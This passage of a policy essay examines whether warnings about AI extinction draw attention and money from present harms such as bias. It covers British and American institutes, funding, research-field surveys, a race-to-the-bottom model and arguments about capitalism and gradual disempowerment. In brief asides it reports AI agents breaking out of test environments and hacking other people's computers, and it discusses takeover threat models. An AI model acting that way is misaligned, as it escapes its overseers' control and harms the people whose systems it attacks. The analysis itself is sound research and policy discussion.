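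Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism. People who reject the distraction claim sometimes point out that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing. Grunewald was less sure, because air pollution contributes to about a tenth of the world's deaths and he thought somebody could fairly complain that climate change gets more attention. But rich countries mostly took up climate change after they had brought air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution.

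Grunewald concluded that the warnings had probably not taken attention or money from present harms so far, but by then he no longer thought the question mattered much. He argued that people who call extinction a distraction mostly think the danger is unreal or unknowable, and that if the two sides agreed about its size, they would have little left to argue about. He is probably right about the dispute, but a minister who takes both extinction and present harms seriously still needs to know whether spending on one will take money from the other.

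### Laws since 2023

Lawmakers have continued to deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some present uses, such as social scoring, and regulates others, such as hiring software. It also puts safety duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. In autumn 2025 California's governor signed one law that makes large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and another that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.

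The EU and California have each legislated for both present harms and future AI. These examples count against one of the effects in the distraction argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed, that talk of existential risk leads politicians to concentrate on future AI. A few examples can't establish the overall balance, though, and even a full count of laws would be hard to interpret, because one strict law can matter more than ten weak ones.

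People who wanted less regulation of any kind were a bigger threat to laws on present harms. The ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI that Dario Amodei opposed in 2025 was part of a budget bill in the US Congress. It had some exceptions, but it could have blocked laws on discrimination as well as catastrophe. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Engadget's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'*.

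### The British institute that dropped bias

Critics have much better evidence in Britain. Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI systems. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government said the institute would look for loss of control, weak safeguards and abilities that could help criminals or terrorists. It also promised tests for harm to society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

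The institute did some of this work. In an experiment it described the following February (AI Safety Institute, 2024), researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers for them. The model suggested that a teenager who liked French and history become a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, but only 13% of the time when they were less affluent. In the second case, it usually recommended becoming a historian instead. The institute chose this as a striking example, so it doesn't show how often models treat people so differently. But it does measure a difference in advice that could affect what a real teenager earns.

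On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, but that claim is hard to reconcile with its original remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, as saying he was "deeply concerned".

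Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, through general work on checking that AI is safe to adopt and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But according to the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the challenge provided only a little over £465,000 for four projects and ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle's letter.

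The four projects found a lot given their funding. One gave language models nearly identical CVs under different names and asked which applicant was best qualified. A model that favoured women for a human resources job favoured men for a job as a senior software engineer. Researchers at King's College London examined a system for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients. It worked less well for people with short medical records, and its training data reflected hospitals' tendency to miss the condition in women. All four projects found some bias in the systems they tested, so Kyle could hardly have relied on the problem being rare.

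Fear of catastrophe probably played a part in the change, but it is harder to say whether it was the cause. In his letter, Kyle justified the new remit by the seriousness of the risks and cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from AI models themselves. A critic can fairly say that the government ranked discrimination below other dangers.

But the timing doesn't fit very well. The government that held a summit about losing control of AI had put bias in the remit. Bias was dropped 15 months later, under a government that was talking mostly about security and economic growth. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle struck "a very similar note" to the US government's warning that week against too much caution about AI. The AI Now Institute, which has often criticised talk of extinction, interpreted the change as a turn towards defence and national security. The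 new remit also covers plenty of present harm, since people already use AI for fraud and to make images of child abuse.

The AI Security Institute's research programme still includes some present harms, but it no longer has an area for discrimination. *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk, including cyberattacks, crime and autonomous systems, and none is for bias. One of the six, societal resilience, covers some of the harms critics care about. The institute mentions chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm, and schools struggling with AI tools that undermine learning.

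### The American campaign against diversity programmes

The reason for the change is clearer in the United States. In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing the risks of AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention misinformation. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the agency is still working on the revision.

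The White House was worried about a different kind of bias, and the plan says the federal government should buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objected that bias in AI is proven and measurable, so removing diversity from the guidance would leave a real fault unaddressed. The audits by Buolamwini and others support that objection, because the error rates they measured don't depend on anyone's opinion of diversity programmes.

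EDUCAUSE's *Trump AI Action Plan* connects the change to the administration's wider effort to end federal programmes on diversity, misinformation and climate change. That effort covered far more than AI and didn't depend on fear of superintelligence. The administration's AI adviser, David Sacks, was openly suspicious of warnings about superintelligence. President Trump had also revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, removing its measures on both discrimination and dangerous AI.

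In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the American body that tests AI for dangerous abilities would receive about $10 million that year. So small a budget is evidence against the claim that fear of catastrophe has diverted federal money from work on fairness.

### What governments and foundations spend

The same report says the AI Security Institute has £360 million of government money behind it, about 770 times what the Fairness Innovation Challenge gave out. That comparison is unfair because it sets a whole institution against a single grant scheme, and Britain's equality and data protection regulators also work on bias in AI. The institute's own grant scheme is a closer match. It offers researchers up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.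 The fairness scheme gave out enough to pay for two grants of that size, with about £65,000 left over, which is very little for a problem that Kyle said his department was handling.

The gap has since widened. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also caused security incidents during tests. After that, anyone responsible for a hospital's computers would have wanted more spending on security, whatever they thought about extinction.

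The October package also included £100 million for a laboratory to protect the country against biological threats. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million more, largely in computing power and free use of their models. The laboratory's first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine development. Both would also help in a natural epidemic, so some of the money for preventing a catastrophe may reduce ordinary illness too.

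Private funding for work on present harms has continued. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to give ordinary people more say in how AI develops. Total philanthropic funding for AI safety and for AI ethics is hard to compare, because a single grant can support both. For example, a project that gives outside researchers access to a company's models could help them look for racial bias, deception or both.

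None of these sums shows where the money would otherwise have gone. A government that gives £120 million to a security institute could take the money from research on discrimination, take it from roads, or borrow it. The British figures are good evidence of the government's priorities, but weak evidence that it diverted money from research on discrimination to AI security.

### How news coverage divides

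Extinction doesn't seem to dominate news coverage of AI risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined coverage in 27 countries, none of them in Latin America, and sorted the risks into six groups. Harm to society came up most, followed by legal problems and violations of rights. Existential risk came fifth, ahead of harm to the environment. People who worry about the water and electricity that data centres use might reasonably object to that order, but people who worry about discrimination or lost jobs have less reason to.

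Journalists also give some present harms more prominence than researchers do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with the research papers in a large MIT collection of writing on AI risks. Misinformation ranked seventh among the papers' subjects and was more prominent in the news. Deliberate misuse ranked second in the news and third in the papers, though misuse could mean either a fake video of a politician or a biological weapon.

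Both studies appeared more than a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, and coverage may have changed since then.

### Two research fields that rarely meet

Research on AI safety has grown enormously. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted the papers that AI conferences accepted in each year from 2020 to 2025.

| Subject of accepted papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 | 1,282 |
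| AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 |
| AI ethics, with a focus on race | 17 | 69 |
| AI ethics, naming Black or African-diaspora communities | 7 | 24 |

Ethics kept between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, and the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled. Safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over the same period. Since ethics didn't shrink as a share of the total, safety must have gained its share from other subjects in AI. Ethics did fall from about 90% to 49% of the papers on either ethics or safety, which someone could use to argue that safety has displaced it, but it fell because the number of safety papers grew faster.

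*Whose Safety?* makes a narrower complaint that the figures support better. Race-focused papers stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research every year. They also remained rare at the four machine learning conferences that publish most safety research, making up 30 of the 3,307 papers on safety and ethics. Research on racial harm didn't decline at those conferences, but there was very little of it to begin with, and the sudden popularity of safety research didn't help it.

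AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 presented at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers with whom and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. If two equally large groups chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50%.

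They also found that a chain of co-authors could connect only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher within five steps. When they shuffled the field labels at random on the same network, this rose to 21.5%. The gap is real, but smaller than a reader might expect from the 83.1% figure.

Roytburg and Miller worry that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between them. This is weak evidence, because the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so a few prolific authors would connect almost any two groups in this network. The fields also overlap more than the keywords suggest. About half the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, and co-authorship misses anyone who reads the other field's work without collaborating on it.

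*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined how AI safety and AI ethics papers treat each other's field. It used four categories, which *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) credits to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. A paper could confront the other field, disengage from it, accept it as a separate concern or try to connect the two. It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, and three quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned safety.

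Of the ethics papers that referred to safety, 5.5% confronted it, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that referred to ethics. Only a quarter of ethics papers mention safety, so fewer than 2% of all ethics papers confront it. People in the two fields argue much more in newspapers than in their research, where they mostly ignore each other.

This separation is slight evidence against displacement. If few researchers cross between the fields, safety probably grew by attracting students and people from other parts of AI, and took few from ethics. Universities might still have hired safety researchers for jobs that would have gone to people in ethics, and a study of published papers wouldn't detect that.

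### What institutions would have done otherwise

Nobody can know what Britain would have done without the warnings of extinction. Sunak might not have founded an AI institute, and nobody would then have run its experiment on career advice. In that case, the warnings led to a little research on bias, which later stopped. But ministers impressed by ChatGPT might instead have founded a smaller institute to study discrimination and fraud. If so, the warnings deprived people who face discrimination of an institute that would have studied the problem.

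Comparing countries could help show whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw money away from present harms. Suppose two similar governments each spent £10 million a year on tackling discrimination by AI before 2023. One then heard many warnings and raised its spending to £12 million, while the other heard few and raised it to £16 million. This would suggest that the warnings reduced the first government's increase by £4 million a year, provided that nothing else explains the difference.

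Few large countries can serve as that comparison, because the warnings reached most of them. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have all created institutes like Britain's. The United States is a partial comparison, because an administration that distrusted the warnings still turned against work on fairness. This shows that a government can do so without any fear of catastrophe, but it doesn't explain Kyle's motives. Budget records and internal memos from his department might help explain them, if they show whether anyone who had worked on bias was reassigned to work on cyberattacks or weapons, and what reason officials gave at the time.

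## Capitalism as a cause of AI catastrophic risk

The journalist Garrison Lovely has argued since 2024 that AI's present harms and catastrophic risks have the same causes. If so, governments may be able to reduce both at once. Lovely, who is on the left, thinks AI could wipe out humanity. He considers capitalism a large part of the reason to fear this, so he doesn't call the fear a distraction from capitalism.

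Lovely made the case at length in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a 2024 cover story in the magazine Jacobin. It opens with powerful people who don't much mind the idea of AI replacing humanity. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, told him that human intelligence and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

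Lovely's argument doesn't depend on anyone holding such views, because it is mostly about money. An AI that could do any job would need no wages or breaks and would never join a union, so employers would pay a fortune for it. The money at stake would also make the AI hard to stop. Lovely responds to the common claim that people could just unplug a dangerous AI by saying that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that the New York Stock Exchange might be easier to unplug. He summed up the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity".

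Lovely's book *Obsolete* (September 2026) describes the AI industry as racing to replace people. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's goal, as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". Lovely prefers to call it "the Obsoleting Machine". Unlike a loom, which makes cloth, this machine would make labour itself, and its owners would no longer depend on workers. In the podcast interview *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie wasn't sure about the word "labour" and described AI as a machine that produces thinking when somebody turns a crank.

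### Worriers, accelerationists, critics and reformers

Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's *Obsolete*, explains how Lovely divides up the debate. Jacobin credited the review to Lovely, apparently by mistake, since the reviewer writes about Lovely as someone else and the book's website credits the review to Christopher Webb.

Worriers think AGI is possible and will probably be catastrophic. Accelerationists also think it is possible, but want it as soon as they can get it. Critics, such as Emily Bender, doubt that anyone can build it and dismiss most talk of it as hype. Any two of these camps agree on something. Critics and worriers both want to restrain the industry, while critics and accelerationists both think today's policy shouldn't be based on hypothetical threats.

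Lovely belongs to a fourth camp, which he calls reformers. They think present harms and possible catastrophes are "symptoms of the same underlying dynamics", namely competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. The present harms he has in mind include chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves.

The same pressures could produce both kinds of harm. A company that expects a rival to release a more entertaining chatbot next month has a reason to skip a long trial of its chatbot with teenagers, and the same reason to skip a long trial of an agent that might break out of its test environment. In both cases a few executives decide, and most of the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say. For this reason, Lovely calls the attempt to build labour-replacing machines "democratically illegitimate" in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already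 Know*.

Lack of accountability can make a terrible gamble attractive. Suppose a company worth £100 billion can earn an extra £10 billion by releasing an AI system early, with a 1% chance of an accident that does £5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £50 billion, five times the gain. But the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. An accident would cost them at most £110 billion, including the extra earnings, so their expected loss is £1.1 billion. On average they gain £8.9 billion from a decision that does £50 billion of damage. Extinction is a little different because the shareholders would die too, but they could still give too little weight to other people's lives.

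Lovely's three causes don't explain every harm equally well. Labeled Faces in the Wild contained few Black faces mainly because of who appeared in the news in the early 2000s, which had little to do with competition between AI companies. The Israeli army's reported use of Lavender in Gaza is a good example of concentrated power and poor accountability, but the army wasn't trying to beat a rival to market. Competition matters most when someone can win by being first.

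### A race between two teams, and between five

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. The rules are simple:

- There are *n* teams. Each has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
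- If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely.

The letter *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

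Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1 and *e* is 1, and neither team knows how able anyone is. If both take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of winning and nobody causes a disaster. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 68%, and its chance of winning safely is 0.8 × 68%, or about 54%. That is better than 50%, so the team lowers its safety, and its rival then has a reason to do the same.

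They stop when both have fallen to 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Neither team wanted this result. Each now has a 25% chance of winning safely, half what it had when both were careful, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The general formula comes from comparing the gain and loss from one more small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to the team than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or total safety (*s* = 1) if that exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The table gives the results when µ is 1.

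| How much each team minds losing (*e*) | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% |

Nobody knows the real value of µ or *e*, so these percentages are not forecasts, and the pattern they show is more useful. For a given µ, the risk depends only on *e* multiplied by *n*, so five teams that moderately mind losing (*e* = 0.4) are as dangerous as two that can't bear to lose (*e* = 1).

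The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. If each team knows its own ability, the chance of disaster in the top row rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because weak teams take bigger risks. The figures are the same if the teams also know one another's abilities, but then it is because the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, so it takes more risk when a rival is close behind. AI companies publish test scores for their new models, so they have a fair idea of who is close behind.

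However, more knowledge of the danger itself might help. RAND, an American research organisation, also modelled a race to AGI and found that incentives will favour speed until there are ways to coordinate based on "common knowledge of the global risks". The two findings are compatible, because knowing how close rivals are gives a team a reason to hurry, but if all the teams know how dangerous AGI is, they have a reason to make a deal.

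Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out a lot. Its race has one winner and no regulators, and safety precautions never attract customers. A bank might well pay more for an AI system that doesn't invent figures, in which case some precautions would help a company compete. The model also doesn't specify why a team minds losing. A team could have a high *e* because it wants money, but also because of patriotism or spite.

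### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic is the best test of the model because it had promised to stop racing under certain conditions. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the protections its models would need at each level of ability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

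In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge, according to Semafor, and replaced it with a more flexible approach. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions, and the new policy does provide for regular risk reports and outside review. But *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept that July. This is very close to what one would expect from the model.

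Anthropic's defence is worth considering, though. In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A slightly altered version of the race model gives an idea of how much this argument can justify. Suppose a developer only wants to avoid a disaster and doesn't care who wins, but its one rival has settled on a safety level of 0.5. If the careful developer takes every precaution, it wins 12.5% of the time, and the chance of avoiding disaster is about 56%. The best it can do is lower its safety to 0.83, which raises its chance of winning to 22% and the chance of avoiding disaster to about 57%.

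So a well-meaning developer can make the world safer by cutting corners, but in this example only by about one percentage point, and only if it is right that it is the more careful developer. If two developers each believe this about themselves, both will cut corners to make the world safer.

OpenAI made similar changes. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly and to check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. That October, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has to consider the public as well as its shareholders. It also removed the cap on what investors could earn, which had existed to stop them from taking all the gains from AGI. Its non-profit foundation kept about a quarter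 of the shares and the power to appoint the board. The cost of competing was part of the reason for removing the cap, as OpenAI had argued that it needed ordinary shares to raise enough capital.

By the summer of 2026, the people running AI labs were describing the race in much the same terms as Armstrong and colleagues. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected.

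That July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200, and Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had already reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted regulation as soon as possible. People trapped in a race have little reason to slow down until a rule binds everyone, so they have good reason to ask for one.

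A company slowing down while its rivals carried on would be evidence against this theory, and Anthropic came close to doing this. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a pause in September that covered only part of the company's training. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to find out why its agents had broken into other people's computers. Still, competition evidently leaves some room for caution, at least after something has gone wrong.

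Some people in the industry don't behave as if they were trapped in the race. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped found Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against people who want AI regulation, according to KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Jensen Huang has argued against a slowdown, and his company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of the competitors, so it makes money whoever wins. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no such player. Lovely's emphasis on concentrated power helps to explain what the model leaves out, which is that some rich and influential people would rather the race continued.

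### Losing influence without an accident

The race is dangerous because an AI might go wrong, but Lovely also worries about AI that works. In *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!*, Lovely says that people are heading for "dystopia or doom", depending on whether the machines follow instructions.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future even if AI improved slowly and never staged a takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A firm needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do the work more cheaply, firms and states that keep relying on people will fall behind those that don't, so they have a reason to replace people with AI.

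People would still have votes and legal rights, but the companies that earned most of the money could weaken those votes by spending it on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A government that depended on these companies for its income would be reluctant to oppose them. Kulveit and colleagues think people's losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics could reinforce one another in this way until people could no longer reverse them.

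*Extinction-level capitalism*, by the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick, makes a similar argument about democracy. Butterick represents people suing AI companies, so he isn't a neutral observer. He borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers in California developed a tomato harvester that was extremely productive but too expensive for small growers. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. The damage happened because the machine worked so well, not because anyone misused it or it malfunctioned.

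Butterick thinks AI could do the same to citizens in general. In 2023 the US government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and 36% from payroll taxes, so it had a strong interest in people having jobs. If AI put 30% of workers out of a job and revenue from these two taxes also fell by 30%, the government would lose about a quarter of its income just as more people needed help. It could tax AI companies instead, but it would then depend on those companies more than on the people it was helping.

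He also shows why employers might replace people before AI is ready. In early 2026, a technology company laid off 40% of its employees, and its chief executive credited AI. Its shares rose by nearly 25%, which may encourage other employers to make cuts without waiting for proof that AI can do the work.

Pensioners are an obvious problem for this argument. Most of them no longer work, yet politicians are afraid to anger them, so people can clearly have political power without being economically useful. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody knows whether a whole population could keep its political influence if the economy needed hardly anyone's work.

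People's bargaining power may also depend less on how much work AI takes over than on which work it leaves. If AI does 90% of the work in a port, but ships can't leave without a human pilot to guide them out, a strike by the pilots still closes the port. People would keep a good deal of bargaining power as long as some essential job required a human.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the slower route more directly to present harms. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. For example, an election full of fake videos might leave a government with too little public trust to manage an epidemic.

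If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk, and it makes little sense to call either one a distraction from the other. But it is hard to show that the harms accumulate, because societies also repair themselves, and a long list of harms doesn't show that they all weaken the same foundations. Butterick uses "extinction" more loosely. He considers literal extinction an esoteric worry and expects a way of life to die instead. Many people would consider that a catastrophe, but they could hope to recover from it.

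### Governments race too

Abolishing private profit doesn't stop a country from developing dangerous technology or lying about accidents. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its national income on research and development than the United States did. It wasn't especially careful either. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials falsely blamed contaminated meat. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster followed in 1986.

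Governments also play a large part in the AI race. The Chinese government directs money to AI for security and national power as well as economic growth. KBIA describes an American "tech right" that opposes regulation partly because it might let China overtake the United States. Even if every American AI company became a nonprofit, the Pentagon would still want to stay ahead of China.

The race model can help compare companies with states. Suppose five companies mind losing only a little (*e* = 0.25), which gives a 20% chance of disaster in the earlier table. If two hostile governments took over the work and each considered the other's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the chance would rise to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity (*e*) could exceed 1 for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and some governments have come closer to that preference than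 any software company has.

If the five companies and the two governments all had an *e* of 0.75, however, the takeover would reduce the chance of disaster from 73% to 33%, because there would be fewer teams. So in the model, public ownership lowers the risk only if the benefit of having fewer competitors outweighs the harm from any added hostility between them. Profit is one source of rivalry, and a government that removed it could introduce a worse one.

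### Whether the trouble is capitalism or competition

Scott Alexander made the most famous version of this objection in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so the pollution wipes out all their profits. If every farm pays $300 a month for a filter, each earns $700.

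Then one owner switches off his filter. He saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. The others notice and switch theirs off too, until nobody earns anything. Alexander thought that arms races and many other disasters have this structure, in which everyone gives up something they value in order to compete and nobody gains from it.

The arithmetic would be the same whether the farms belonged to shareholders, villages or workers' co-operatives. This is a serious problem for the slogan "capitalism versus humanity". It is less of a problem for Lovely's later argument in *Obsolete*, which blames capitalism for less and is stronger partly for that reason. The competitive pressure, concentrated power and unaccountable decisions it describes can all exist without capitalism, and the Soviet laboratory in Sverdlovsk had at least two of the three.

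Capitalism might still make the race much faster. Under capitalism, owners can buy computers, use them to build AI and keep the profits, while an official who spent a fifth of a country's income on computers wouldn't personally get rich. Butterick cites a Washington Post estimate that companies will spend $700 billion on AI in 2026. When readers of the 2024 article raised the Soviet example, Lovely answered that governments have to balance growth and military strength against stability and popularity, whereas companies can pass the risk on to everybody else. He added that the leading AI developers are all companies. He accepted that socialist countries would face strong pressure to build AGI, a point the philosopher David Chalmers had made when Lovely interviewed him.

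Some of Lovely's readers agreed that capitalism speeds AI up but doubted that the difference was big enough to matter. That depends on what people would do with the extra time. Suppose each year of preparation raises the chance of handling superintelligence safely by three percentage points. If another economic system delayed superintelligence by one year, the chance would rise by three points, which seems too little to justify a revolution. A ten-year delay would raise it by 30 points, which few other policies could match. Nobody has a good estimate of how long the delay would be. The Soviet record suggests that a planned economy can move quickly when its leaders feel threatened. But the leaders also have to decide that the technology is worth having, and Soviet leaders were not trying to make workers unnecessary.

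### Whether a different economy would make safety research needless

Someone who blames capitalism for AI risk might conclude that engineers are working on the wrong problem, because if the race to build AI makes it unsafe, we could end the race instead of working on the mathematics. Swoboda and colleagues examine a closely related argument, which they call the argument from human frailty.

The argument's premise is that AI can threaten human existence only in combination with human frailty, meaning ordinary limitations of individuals and organisations, including ignorance, selfishness and recklessness. For example, a company trains a model carelessly, a regulator misses the problem, or a politician gives the model control of a weapon. People can therefore reduce the danger by reducing these failings, which they have plenty of other reasons to do. The conclusion is that there is little need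 to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

A socialist version would replace frailty with the profit motive. It has the same appeal, since better working conditions and more democratic companies would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless. It also has the same faults and an additional one. Human failings contribute to most disasters, but a government laboratory could build a misaligned AI without any profit motive.

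Swoboda and colleagues doubt that even human frailty is always necessary for a disaster. Several groups of researchers might each do something sensible, and the danger might appear only when somebody combined their results. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is also a form of frailty. But if every mistake counts as frailty, the argument amounts to saying that people could avoid disasters by not making mistakes. Useful advice requires working out which mistakes matter, and that may take the same research on superintelligence that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

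Swoboda and colleagues add that superintelligence may give people only one chance to get things right, and that they may not be able to overcome their failings well enough or soon enough. Leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong. A society run by either side would need some protection against its own mistakes. Swoboda and colleagues still think the argument contains an important truth, since reducing ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI.

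In the race model, any team can choose total safety by going slowly enough, which is a less obvious version of the same mistake. Real developers may not have that option. Evan Hubinger has said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and a company can't carry out a plan that nobody has, no matter how much time its shareholders allow.

Suppose the best available methods give a safety level of 0.7. Two bitter rivals with µ at 1 would still choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster would be 50%. If they made peace and took every precaution they knew of, it would fall to 30%, and lowering it further would take better methods. But if researchers raised the limit to 0.9 while the rivals were still racing, the risk would stay at 50%, because neither team was fully using the methods it already had. In this example, political change and technical work each make the other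 more useful.

Some technical work would help even during a race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend research into kinds of AI for which skipping precautions brings little advantage. If total safety slowed a team only half as much, this would be equivalent to doubling µ from 1 to 2. With *e* at 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. Engineers who find precautions that slow development less are therefore weakening the pressure that Lovely blames on competition, and they can do it without waiting for economic reform. They can do much less about gradual disempowerment, because an AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still leave everyone else without a job or any influence.

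## Where the remedies agree, where they conflict, and who works together

Engineers can make precautions cheaper, but they can't decide who owns AI or who pays when it does damage, so people on both sides also want governments to act. The two sides often ask for the same laws for different reasons. The table compares nine common demands.

| Demand | Reason from present harms | Reason from catastrophic risk | Do the two fit? |
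|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | People harmed by a chatbot or hiring tool could get compensation. | Companies would have more to lose from releasing a dangerous system early. | Serves both, except in the largest disasters |
| Transparency and audits | Outsiders could measure whether a system treats some groups worse. | Outsiders could test for deception and dangerous abilities. | Serves both |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff could report a discriminatory product without losing their jobs. | Staff could report a hidden accident or a skipped test. | Serves both |
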